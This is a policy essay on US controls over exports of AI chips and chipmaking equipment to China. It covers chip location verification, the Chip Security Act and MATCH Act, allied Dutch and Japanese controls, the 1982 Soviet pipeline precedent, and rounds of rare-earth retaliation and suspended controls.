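Location verification would let the seller or the government check whether a chip is still roughly where it should be. One method measures how long the chip takes to answer a trusted server at a known location. The server sends a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key stored in its hardware and returns. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets the answer within 10 milliseconds, the signal has traveled at most 2,000 kilometers there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometers away. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometers away, would take at least 38 milliseconds. The owner can delay the answer but can't speed it up, so they can't make a distant chip appear close.

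The method can show that a chip is not in China, but it can't identify the building or the user. Someone who extracted the secret key from a chip in Shanghai could also have a small computer in Singapore answer in its place. If a chip stops answering, the government learns that something may be wrong but not where the chip went.

Much of the technology for verifying chip location exists. Google was already tracking the location of its own AI chips in 2025, according to Reuters. Nellis and Martina reported in *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* that Nvidia had built location verification by that December. Dorsey (2026) notes in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that developers have demonstrated the delay method on H100s.

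Location checks would do little about licensed H200s, because those chips are supposed to be in China. It is unclear who uses them, and IAPS considers this nearly impossible to verify.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a House version six days later (Mulligan 2025, *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*). The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. This version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism that can reliably show whether covered chips sent abroad have been diverted. Commerce can choose among several methods, including location signals and inspections.

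The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, describes a further duty to tell Commerce when a chip turns up somewhere other than its licensed location. The bill's March text applies to chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. Read literally, it would not cover chips already abroad until they changed hands or crossed a border.

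The Act is part of the defense bill that was awaiting final votes on December 9, 2026, and negotiators may have changed some of these terms. Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott has agreed to include it, but Techkoll also mentions concern that Congress could tie the defense bill to a temporary budget measure.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's staff told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this," though they never put it in writing (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Since Nvidia has built a version of the technology, cost and the effect on customers seem like more serious objections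 than feasibility. Some supporters also have commercial interests. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* (Perlo, 2026) reports that companies specializing in tracking shipments back the bill.

Other critics think the Act is too weak. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that Commerce could settle for "periodic" inspections, which need not be unannounced. An owner who knew the date could bring missing chips back for the day, or hide ones that shouldn't be there.

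### Chips that need a renewed license

The Chip Security Act would make exports easier to check but not to revoke. Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a provision that the bill may not be read as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism." (Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside an approved area.)

Researchers at the Center for a New American Security and RAND described a stronger option in 2024. Each chip would carry a counter and a key for checking digital signatures. Its owner would periodically load a signed license that let only that chip do a certain amount of work. When the allowance ran out, the chip would slow down or stop until the owner loaded another license. The chip would not need an internet connection. If licenses lasted 90 days, a government could stop all 500,000 chips in the earlier example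 within about three months by refusing to renew them. This remains mostly a proposal, and it would be hard to add securely to chips that have already left the factory.

Such a chip would have to resist tampering by an owner with years of physical access, good laboratories and perhaps a government's help. The signing system would also be a target, because anyone who took control of it could disable data centers around the world. Nvidia's public position is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware."

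Revocable chips could also drive away customers who thought the government might use its power to disable chips, even if it never did. In the model of switching suppliers, a buyer that would lose $200 million in future supplies from a cut-off left its foreign supplier when the yearly risk rose above 25%. If a cut-off also disabled the chips the buyer already had and doubled the loss to $400 million, the buyer would leave at any risk above 12.5%.

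Revocability could also attract some customers. If officials knew they could undo a sale, they might approve exports they would otherwise refuse, and a buyer with no other source of good chips would probably prefer revocable chips to none. China is unlikely to accept such terms. Its internet regulator questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in 2025, when American lawmakers were only proposing location checks. A country that trusts the United States more, or has no domestic supplier like Huawei, might accept them.

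Chinese companies' use of rented chips shows that buyers who need computing power will accept a considerable risk of losing access to it. Renting puts less money at risk than buying, however, because a customer who loses a rental stops paying for it, while a buyer of 500,000 revocable chips at $27,000 each would have spent $13.5 billion on hardware that another government could turn off.

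## Allied makers of chips and chipmaking equipment

The US government can stop American companies from selling chipmaking equipment to China, but Chinese factories can buy much of the same equipment from Dutch and Japanese companies. An American control on that equipment therefore depends on the Dutch and Japanese governments restricting sales too.

### How a foreign machine comes under American law

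US export rules generally do not apply to foreign-made goods bound for China if controlled American parts make up no more than 25% of their value. For example, if a company builds a machine abroad with $5 million of these parts and sells it to a Chinese chip factory for $50 million, the American share is 10%, so under that test the company does not need the US government's permission.

The foreign direct product rule adds another test. Since December 2024, certain kinds of chipmaking equipment have fallen under US law if they contain even one chip from a factory that uses American tools, and nearly every modern machine does. The seller needs a license from BIS unless it ships from a country BIS has exempted for having similar controls. More than 30 countries are exempt, including the Netherlands and Japan, but South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia are not. A company could therefore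 need a US license to ship a machine from its Malaysian factory but not to ship an identical one from its Dutch factory.

Two older ASML machines, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, show how such an exemption can lead an ally to adopt its own controls. In October 2023, BIS claimed authority over these machines, however little American content they had, if they were going to a factory that made advanced chips. The claim did not apply if the exporting country controlled the machines itself. A Dutch license requirement took effect on September 7, 2024, and ASML began applying to the Dutch government for licenses instead of the US government. The United States got the restriction it wanted, while the Dutch government kept formal control of its exports. The restriction also became harder to reverse, because a US president who wanted China to have the machines would now need Dutch agreement.

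The US foreign direct product rule can work even if allies don't impose matching controls. In May 2020 the United States extended it to chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs using American tools. Huawei was TSMC's second-largest customer, accounting for about 14% of its revenue, yet TSMC took no new Huawei orders and stopped shipping to the company that September. TSMC could not have replaced its American tools quickly enough to avoid the rule, and other customers soon took up the capacity Huawei had used.

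### Why a control without allies leaks

Imagine that Chinese factories spend $3 billion a year on a type of machine that companies in three countries make equally well, so each country sells $1 billion worth. Each government would give up as much as $1.2 billion in sales to keep the machines out of China entirely. All three would therefore accept a joint ban, which would cost each country $1 billion in sales.

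If one country bans exports alone, China buys the same number of machines from the other two, whose sales rise to $1.5 billion each. If a second country joins, the third sells all $3 billion worth and so has the most to lose by joining. It refuses, because it would give up $3 billion in sales for a complete ban it values at $1.2 billion. The first two countries then lose their sales without reducing China's supply.

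The United States, the Netherlands and Japan could avoid this by acting on the same day. Otherwise, the first two to act have to offer the third something worth more than $1.8 billion a year, or threaten it with a loss of that size. The United States acted first, in October 2022, before the Dutch and Japanese had agreed to anything, and has since used both persuasion and threats.

An export control is much harder to get around when only one company makes the machine a factory needs. ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. It has never shipped one to China, because the Dutch government, under American pressure, let its export license lapse in 2019. But a factory that can't buy etching machines from the American company Lam Research can try Japan's Tokyo Electron. One reluctant ally can therefore undermine a control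 on etching machines, while the Dutch government could keep EUV machines out of China even if every other government dropped its controls.

### The Dutch and Japanese controls

Japan began requiring licenses for 23 types of chipmaking equipment on July 23, 2023. The Netherlands did the same on September 1 for ASML's more advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which use light of a longer wavelength than extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines and print most of the layers in most chips. Neither rule names China. The rules took effect 289 and 329 days after the American controls, so Chinese buyers had time to stock up.

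China's share of ASML's machine sales, excluding servicing, rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third, partly because of stockpiling. ASML said it was also filling older Chinese orders while other customers postponed theirs. The House select committee on China found that the five largest equipment makers, three of them American, sold $38 billion in goods to China in 2024, 66% more than in 2022. Much of this equipment was legal to sell because it was for making older kinds of chips.

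China's share of ASML's sales has fallen since then. ICTbusiness' *ASML Expects Significant Sales Drop in China* (2025) puts it at 42% of system sales in the third quarter of 2025, down from 47% a year earlier. *New Momentum, Old Problems*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, gives 27% of total revenue for 2025 as a whole. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) gives a more recent figure of about a fifth.

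If China's share of ASML's revenue was 27% in 2025 and is about a fifth in 2026, Chinese customers are spending about as much as before while other customers spend more. ASML's revenue in 2025 was €32.7 billion, and 27% of that is about €8.8 billion. In its second-quarter results, ASML (2026) forecast revenue of €43 billion to €45 billion for 2026, and a fifth of the midpoint is also €8.8 billion. China has accounted for an even larger share of Tokyo Electron's sales, about two-fifths in the year that ended in March 2025.

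Strong demand elsewhere should make it easier for ASML to give up Chinese customers. Immersion DUV machines are the type most at issue with China, and ASML could make about 130 of them in 2026. It plans to increase that capacity by 30% for 2027, to about 170, and is looking into another 30% increase for 2028. A company expanding this fast can probably sell many of the machines meant for Chinese customers to other buyers, although chipmakers outside China may not want the same models.

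### Korean memory factories in China

Samsung makes roughly 40% of its flash memory in Xi'an, China, and SK Hynix makes a similar share of its DRAM, the working memory in computers, in Wuxi. Both factories depend on American equipment and spare parts, so the October 2022 rule could have gradually shut them down. Within days BIS gave both companies permission to keep importing for a year. In October 2023 it made the permission open-ended through its validated end-user program, which lets approved factories import equipment without individual licenses.

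On August 29, 2025, BIS announced that it would end this status on December 31. It said it would license whatever the factories needed to keep running, but not equipment to expand them or upgrade their technology. It expected about 1,000 more license applications a year. Shortly before the deadline, Reuters reported that the US government had instead given both companies an annual approval for 2026.

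The permission never lapsed, probably because a cutoff would have hurt the United States and South Korea as well as China. CSIS reports that memory prices rose about 90% in the first quarter of 2026 and that data centers were expected to account for 70% of demand that year. If the Korean factories had stopped, American cloud companies would have paid even more, and Chinese memory makers such as CXMT would have gained customers.

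An annual approval still gives Washington some power. Unlike a delivered chip, a factory constantly needs parts, so a refusal would start to disrupt production within months. Annual approval also discourages investment, because a new production line takes years to pay for itself and Samsung and SK Hynix can't count on having permission for more than one. If they put their new capacity in other countries, their Chinese factories will matter less each year, and the United States will find it easier to cut off the factories' supplies.

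### The MATCH Act

Members of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in April 2026. It would ban sales of DUV lithography machines to all of China and write restrictions on five Chinese chip companies into law, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. Allies would have 150 days to match the American controls. After that, BIS would have to claim authority over all allied chipmaking tools built with American technology, according to *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) by the advocacy group FDD Action.

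Supporters of the MATCH Act want to stop China from buying from other countries what American companies can't sell it. They also object to allied companies servicing machines in Chinese factories when American engineers are barred from doing so. "Without these tools, China can't make their own chips," said Representative Brian Mast in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026).

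The version before Mast's committee, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), lengthened the deadline to 240 days, with one possible 60-day extension. It would leave officials to identify the most important machines and Chinese factories within 90 days of enactment. If an ally had not adopted equivalent controls by the deadline, the United States would have to apply its own to that ally's exports. Any American content would be enough to bring a machine under those controls, and officials would presume that the chips inside it came from American technology. Officials could also restrict the use of essential American parts in machines bound for China, which would be stronger pressure because ASML needs a continuing supply of those parts.

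The bill also addresses the risk that an ally might join and then relax its controls. Once an ally had aligned, the United States could lift its controls on that ally's exports. If officials later found that the ally had "materially weakened" its own control, even just by approving licenses more freely, they would have to reimpose the American control within 60 days. This should make an ally's control more durable, since repealing it would not free the ally's companies to sell. The allies would have no similar way to deter the United States from relaxing its own controls.

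The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a June proposal to add the Act to the defense bill, kept the 240-day period. Its definition of a countrywide ban excludes existing factories in China if a company based outside China and the other listed countries owns and runs them. This exclusion would help Samsung and SK Hynix, but it would not cover new factories. The section would expire after five years.

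Techkoll, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that the defense bill awaiting final votes on December 9, 2026, includes a version of the Act that would press allies to stop servicing tools in Chinese chip factories. The final deadline may differ from the House's 240 days, since Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) still gave the deadline as 150 days in late November. If the bill becomes law in December with a 240-day deadline, allies will have until about August 2027.

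Allied governments have objected mostly to the method. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not have its policies dictated to it," and said his priority was to remove the Act from the defense bill. People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Rob Jetten called it "extremely unwise." Chinese state media have an interest in exaggerating the dispute, but IO+, a Dutch outlet, also describes the government as determined to stop the bill and reports that Sjoerdsma planned talks in Washington on December 9 and 10.

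Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), citing Politico, reports that Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on November 30. Germany has its own stake because Zeiss and Trumpf supply ASML with essential parts. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that "controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed" and that European controls did not leak. The bill's supporters dispute the claim about leaks, with some reason, because the Dutch controls still allow sales of some machines that the bill would ban.

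The MATCH Act would put up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, which would be most of what it earns in China, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), citing the newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad. CSIS reports that Chinese companies make only about 1% of the lithography equipment the country needs. Supporters of the bill see such figures as a reason to act while China has no alternative. CSIS argues instead that the West has more influence if China keeps buying, and that a ban would speed up China's own development.

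### The Soviet gas pipeline, 1981–82

The closest precedent for the MATCH Act involved a Soviet gas pipeline and ended badly for the United States. In 1981, Western European companies agreed to help the Soviet Union build the pipeline, which was to run about 4,500 kilometers from Siberia toward Western Europe. European banks lent much of the money, which the Soviet Union expected to repay from gas sales. Nuovo Pignone of Italy was to build 57 of the 125 large turbines needed for the compressor stations, AEG-Kanis of West Germany 47 and John Brown of Britain 21. All three companies used a General Electric design and rotors made in GE's American factories.

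Poland's Communist government imposed martial law on December 13, 1981. President Reagan held Moscow partly responsible, and on December 29 he stopped exports of American oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. By then GE had shipped rotors for more than 20 turbines. The French company Alsthom-Atlantique also had a GE license and a contract to make 40 spare rotor sets, so the Europeans could equip about half the turbines without further American deliveries. Caterpillar, which had been due to sell pipelaying tractors to the Soviet Union, lost business to Komatsu of Japan.

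Reagan then pressed the allies to stop lending to the Soviet Union on easy terms, but they conceded little at a summit in Versailles in early June 1982. On June 18, he extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies that used American technology under license. The extension covered contracts they had already signed, contrary to the principle exporters call contract sanctity.

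European governments rejected the extension. The European Community told Washington in August that it violated international law. France said its companies must honor their contracts, and on August 23 it formally ordered Dresser France, the subsidiary of a Texas company, to deliver compressors for the pipeline. Britain used a 1980 law, the Protection of Trading Interests Act, to forbid John Brown and three other companies to obey the American ban. Italy and West Germany also supported delivery but issued no similar legal order. In September, a Dutch court told the local subsidiary of another American company to deliver equipment bound for the Soviet Union.

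Dresser France had to disobey either the French or the American government. It shipped its first compressors on August 26, and the Commerce Department immediately cut off both it and another French company, Creusot-Loire, from American goods and technology. By early October, the department had also penalized companies in Italy, Britain and West Germany. It soon limited the penalties to oil and gas equipment, which made them much easier to bear.

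Reagan lifted both the original ban and its extension on November 13, 1982, 148 days after announcing the extension. He said the allies had agreed to tighten controls on strategic goods, study their trade with the Soviet bloc and sign no new Soviet gas contracts during the study. The same day, France denied being party to any such agreement. Gas from the new pipeline reached France in January 1984, roughly on schedule.

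### Could allies defy Washington over chips?

European governments could order deliveries in 1982 because the goods were already in their countries and a French factory could make the most important American part. The Soviet Union was also developing its own turbines. The American ban could delay the pipeline and raise its cost, but was unlikely to stop it.

ASML could not defy the US government for long. Its EUV machines need light sources from a subsidiary in San Diego, which the Dutch government cannot order to ship them. DUV machines depend less on the United States, because the Japanese company Gigaphoton makes lasers for them and Nikon makes competing machines. With enough time and money, Europe and Japan could probably make DUV machines with very little American content. The MATCH Act would give them a reason to try, and if they succeeded, later US controls would be weaker.

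Companies may also obey the US government when their own governments tell them not to. After the United States left the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018, the EU updated a law that forbids European companies from complying with certain American sanctions. The French oil company Total left Iran anyway, because it depended on American banks and investors. ASML has more American customers and suppliers than Dresser France did, so a European order to keep selling to China would put it in a very difficult position.

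The allies also agree with Washington more than they did in 1982. Western Europe wanted the pipeline for gas and jobs, and many of its leaders saw trade with Moscow as a way to reduce tensions. The Dutch and Japanese already block China's access to the most advanced chipmaking equipment, but they disagree with Congress about older machines, servicing and who should decide. An agreement seems much more likely than it was over the pipeline, but it would probably be narrower than what the MATCH Act would impose.

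### Research on allied cooperation

Mastanduno's *Economic Containment* (1992) is a history of CoCom, the committee in which the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan agreed on what not to sell to Communist countries. He distinguishes a strategic embargo, which covers goods of real military importance, from economic warfare, which aims to weaken the other side's whole economy. The allies supported a strategic embargo for decades but abandoned economic warfare in 1954, when they sharply cut the list of restricted goods. In his account, cooperation also depended on American leadership, and it suffered in the 1970s when the United States asked for many exceptions.

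On that evidence, the Dutch and Japanese will find it easier to keep banning exports of EUV machines than of machines that make chips for cars and washing machines. But the distinction is less clear for chips than it was for most goods on the CoCom list. SMIC makes some of Huawei's AI chips on DUV machines, and a factory that buys a DUV machine to make ordinary chips may be able to use it for advanced ones.

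In *Coercive Cooperation* (1992), Martin examined about 100 sanctions cases since the Second World War and studied individual disputes, including the one over the pipeline. Other countries cooperated more when the leading country bore high costs itself and when an international institution had called for the sanctions. She argues that by accepting a large loss, a government convinces others that it won't back out and leave them to pay. Part of the correlation may arise because governments accept large losses mainly in disputes that their allies also care about.

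The United States did poorly on the first condition in 1982. Reagan had lifted a partial embargo on grain sales to the Soviet Union in 1981, so American farmers were selling grain there while he told European companies to give up their contracts. The Dutch can make a similar complaint now, because the United States licensed the H200 for China and took 25% of the proceeds. Congress's package is more consistent than the President's policy because it would restrict Nvidia and American equipment makers as well as ASML.

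No institution can meet the second condition. CoCom dissolved in 1994, and its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, decides by consensus and includes Russia, which can therefore block new controls. The Netherlands and Japan both adopted national equipment controls in 2023, so CSIS's claim that their governments can't impose controls outside Wassenaar seems too strong. But each government had to act under its own law and defend the decision at home.

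Negotiating export controls with allies requires officials who know the technology. CSIS reports that BIS has cut back staff contacts with foreign governments and restricted travel to Wassenaar meetings, and that many officials who negotiated the earlier agreements have left. Under the MATCH Act, their successors would have less than a year to agree with several governments at once on which machines to ban and which factories to exempt.

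## Retaliation and controls traded in negotiations

Allies can weaken an American control by declining to join it, and China can weaken one by withholding something the United States needs. Rare earths, a group of 17 metals, have given China the most leverage. China mines most of the world's supply and refines more than 90% of it, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). In April 2025, two days after President Trump announced sweeping new tariffs, China began requiring licenses to export seven of the metals. They include dysprosium and terbium, which keep the magnets in electric motors and missiles working at high temperatures. Carmakers ran short within weeks, and Ford closed a Chicago plant for a week that May.

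Since then, each government has restricted the other's supplies several times, and they have usually later suspended the newest restrictions together. Most suspensions have an expiry date.

### Why governments suspend controls instead of repealing them

Suppose an American export control is worth $5 billion a year to the United States and costs China $10 billion. Suppose also that China's retaliatory control costs the United States $20 billion a year and is worth $1 billion to China after lost sales. Enforcing both controls would leave the United States $15 billion a year worse off than suspending both, and China $9 billion worse off, so both governments would prefer a joint suspension.

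Each government would do best by enforcing its own control while the other suspends. Neither wants to repeal first, because a repealed rule is a weaker threat than a suspended one. An expiry date on a suspension preserves the threat, but either government could reimpose its control sooner, so in practice the date mostly sets a deadline for the next round of talks.

The bargain will last only as long as the United States depends on China for rare earths. If new mines and magnet factories cut the cost of Chinese retaliation from $20 billion to $4 billion, the United States would gain by enforcing its control whatever China did. Building that capacity will take years. In July 2025 the US Defense Department agreed to invest in MP Materials, which owns the country's only large rare earth mine, but the company's second magnet factory is not due to open until 2028.

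### The Affiliates Rule

A Chinese company on the Entity List could often keep buying American goods through a subsidiary that was not on it. On September 29, 2025, BIS extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed firms.

BIS added up the stakes of different listed owners, so a company owned 30% by one and 20% by another was covered. The rule also applied down chains of ownership. If a listed firm owned half of company A, and A owned half of company B, the restrictions applied to B, although the listed firm's effective share of B was only a quarter. *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*, a memo by Egan, Fisch and colleagues from the law firm Skadden, explains that the rule also covered companies owned by firms on BIS's list of military buyers or by firms under some Treasury sanctions. A temporary license exempted many sales to allied countries.

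The rule immediately brought thousands of Chinese companies under the restrictions, and exporters had to work out which ones. If an exporter knew that a listed firm held a stake in its customer but could not find out how large the stake was, the exporter needed a license.

On October 9, China announced its broadest rare earth controls yet. The controls added five metals to the licensing system and covered mining and magnet-making technology, industrial diamonds and some battery materials. For the first time, China also claimed authority over goods made abroad. A foreign product would need a Chinese license if controlled Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of its value. The usual American threshold for goods bound for China is 25%. China also said it would review exports for making advanced chips case by case.

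Chinese officials cited the Affiliates Rule as a provocation. It probably affected the timing of China's rules more than their content, since rules this detailed would be hard to write in ten days.

Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods. He and President Xi Jinping then met in Busan, South Korea, on October 30 and agreed to a truce. BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year from November 10, after 42 days in force, and China suspended its October controls for about the same period. China's immediate concession was smaller because most of its October controls had not yet taken effect.

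The suspension went further than a bargain with China required. Egan and colleagues point out that it also lifted the rule's restrictions on companies whose listed owners are from other countries. Neither of BIS's two notices suspending the rule mentions China or the trade talks.

### The extension to January 2027

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced on September 23, 2026, that the United States and China would extend their trade truce by two months, to January 10, 2027. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026), he said they wanted to see whether they could make "a bigger deal" instead of a series of small ones.

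BIS filed its extension on November 5. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that China followed on November 9, a day before its own suspension ran out, with a short statement that gave no details beyond the new date. China's extension covers six notices from October 2025, according to Makhana Mornings' *China extends a limited export-control pause to January 10* (2026).

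The same day, China extended its suspension of a ban on selling 16 American organizations dual-use goods, which have civilian and military uses. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) adds that exporters must still apply for a license for each sale. Under the suspension, China has replaced the ban with case-by-case review, much as the United States did for the H200.

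Two weeks later, China also extended its suspension of a ban on sales to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chips and weapons. That suspension runs to January 27, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). The later date would let Beijing see what Washington does on January 10 before deciding about the metals, but the date may just reflect when the previous suspension ended.

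| Control | Imposed by | Announced | Suspended until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliates Rule | United States | September 2025 | January 10, 2027 |
| Expanded rare earth and battery controls | China | October 2025 | January 10, 2027 |
| Ban on dual-use sales to 16 US organizations | China | April 2025 | About January 10, 2027 |
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the US | China | December 2024 | January 27, 2027 |
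| Licenses for the first seven rare earths | China | April 2025 | Not suspended |
| Ban on dual-use sales to US military users | China | December 2024 | Not suspended |

China has kept the controls in the last two rows throughout. The licensing system for the first seven rare earths matters most, because it lets China slow shipments of metals used in high-performance magnets without announcing it.

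### What short renewals do to companies

A two-month suspension is too short for many supply contracts. Suppose companies place orders at a steady rate and learn of each renewal only at the last moment. If delivery takes three months, a quarter of the orders placed during a one-year suspension will arrive after it expires, compared with all of the orders placed during a two-month suspension.

The risk that a renewal will fail also grows considerably as more are needed. If each has a 90% chance of happening, the chance of six in a row, enough to cover a year, is only 53%. China Briefing's *Xi-Trump Meeting in Washington* (2026) describes the clarity from the latest extension as important but short-lived. However, companies had 48 days' informal notice of that extension because Bessent spoke well before the old deadline.

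A suspended rule can still have some effect. Egan and colleagues advised companies to use the one-year suspension to trace who owned their customers and reduce their exposure, which is much of what the rule would have made them do. A company that drops a doubtful customer during the suspension may not take it back. In *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025), BIS estimated that the pause would reduce license applications by 245, a small number compared with the thousands of companies covered. The number may be low partly because some exporters would have given up the sale instead of applying.

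Short suspensions also encourage stockpiling. A Chinese subsidiary that expects the Affiliates Rule to return has a reason to buy American parts now, and an American magnet buyer has the same reason to stock up on dysprosium. Larger stockpiles will reduce the harm from either control if it returns.

### Chip design software

Engineers need specialized software to lay out chips with billions of transistors. Most of it comes from the American companies Synopsys and Cadence and from the US-based design software business of Germany's Siemens. In May 2025 the United States and China agreed in Geneva to cut tariffs, and Washington expected rare earth shipments to recover. When China was slow to license those shipments, BIS sent the three companies letters requiring licenses for sales to China.

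After further talks in London in June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States would ease its measures as China approved rare earth exports. BIS withdrew the letters in early July but left in place a narrower 2022 control on software for designing the most advanced type of transistor.

The restriction was almost purely a bargaining move, since BIS imposed it during a dispute over rare earths and lifted it when the dispute eased. Synopsys still lost business because of it. In September the company reported weak sales of its ready-made circuit designs, and its shares fell by more than a third in a day. It blamed the weak sales on the restrictions, which it said had disrupted new chip projects in China, on problems at a large manufacturing customer, and on some of its own decisions. Chinese customers had also learned that they could lose updates and technical support within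 days.

### Nexperia

The Affiliates Rule also affected a dispute in the Netherlands. Nexperia, a Dutch company, makes simple chips that often cost a few cents each, and cars contain hundreds of them. Its Chinese owner, Wingtech, had been on the Entity List since December 2024, so the rule would have restricted Nexperia too.

On September 30, 2025, a day after BIS issued the rule, the Dutch government used a 1952 law to give itself the power to block major decisions at Nexperia. It said it feared that the company's chief executive, who was also Wingtech's founder, was moving technology and production out of Europe. An Amsterdam court suspended him. The government denied acting at Washington's request, but court papers showed that American officials had said in June that he would probably have to be replaced if Nexperia wanted an exemption from the coming rule.

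On October 4, China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, which packaged about 70% of the chips the company made in Europe. Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico, and other carmakers warned that they might have to do the same. China began granting exemptions after the Busan meeting, and the Dutch government suspended its order on November 19, 50 days after issuing it.

The court's suspension of Nexperia's chief executive was a separate decision and stayed in force. The company's Dutch head office and Chinese factory also continued their dispute over payments and silicon wafer supplies.

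### The remote access rule as a test

In 2025 the US government eased its restrictions on the H20, chip design software and the subsidiaries of listed firms while negotiating with Beijing. These changes made its export controls look like bargaining tools.

The remote access rule of November 2026 is hard to reconcile with that view because it took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. A government that cared only about a trade deal would probably have waited, or offered at the meeting to suspend the rule. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the meeting was warm but left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved.

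Domestic politics seems to explain the timing better. Calls for tighter controls grew after Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia, according to *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026). In *Nvidia*, a National Review opinion piece, Stuttaford (2026) treats the rule as a consequence of that scandal and cites reports that the Commerce Department had favored a softer approach than other parts of the administration. But officials were already working on the rule in August, so the scandal can only have hastened or strengthened it. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), Representative John Moolenaar, the committee's chair, said the most advanced chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy."

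The administration may still trade away the remote access rule. It imposed the Affiliates Rule only a month before the Busan meeting, where that rule became part of the bargain. If Washington suspends the remote access rule around January 10 in return for rare earths, the view that the controls are bargaining chips will look much stronger.

Some older controls have survived every round of talks so far. On December 3, 2024, the day after BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. China has since suspended its ban, but the memory control remains in place. China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen Trump seemed to separate limits on the most sophisticated chips from continued sales of less advanced products. The H200 fits that distinction and is the clearest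 case of the U.S. government easing a control from 2022, but the government openly asked for a share of the revenue rather than a Chinese concession.

### China's response so far

China objected to the remote access rule at once. Its foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and promised "necessary measures," according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry asked for talks and said China would take countermeasures if the United States insisted on going its own way.

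A week later, China extended its suspension of the metals ban, and a Chinese trade researcher told Global Times that the extension showed "continued goodwill and flexibility." On December 1 the commerce ministry answered an American warning to businesses by again accusing the United States of suppressing China through export controls, as Xinhua's *Chinese commerce ministry firmly opposes U.S. business advisory on China* (2026) reports, but it announced no countermeasure.

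China retaliated in August after the US telecommunications regulator and the Department of Homeland Security took measures against Chinese companies. It tightened controls on drone parts, put six American organizations on a countermeasure list and opened an investigation into imported office equipment. Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026) quotes the commerce ministry as promising further countermeasures if new restrictions followed.

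Beijing may be holding back in November and December because it hopes to deal with Trump directly. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told China Money Network that Chinese officials blamed the latest restrictions on divisions inside the administration and therefore had a reason to protect their relationship with the President. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December. A new Congress takes office a week before the truce expires, and an analyst at the International Crisis Group expects Democrats to press for stricter chip controls.

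China can also easily retaliate later, because its October 2025 controls will resume automatically if it does nothing by January 10.

### What research on sanctions shows

*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007), by Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, contains the best-known dataset on sanctions outcomes. It covers 204 episodes, most from the 20th century, and rates 70 (34%) as at least partly successful. Sanctions that sought a modest policy change succeeded in 22 of 43 episodes (51%). Those meant to weaken another country's military, the closest category to chip controls, succeeded in 9 of 29 (31%). These ratings are judgments, and it is often hard to tell whether a sanction caused the outcome.

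Sanctions also end without succeeding, so *The Termination of International Sanctions* (Attia, Grauvogel and von Soest, 2020) treats compliance by the target and capitulation by the government that imposed the sanction as separate outcomes. A related dataset by Attia and Grauvogel covers sanctions from 1990 to 2018. *Ending Economic Coercion* (Krustev and Morgan, 2011) studies domestic politics together with bargaining between governments. It belongs to a research program whose dataset has grown to 1,412 cases of threatened or imposed sanctions between 1945 and 2005.

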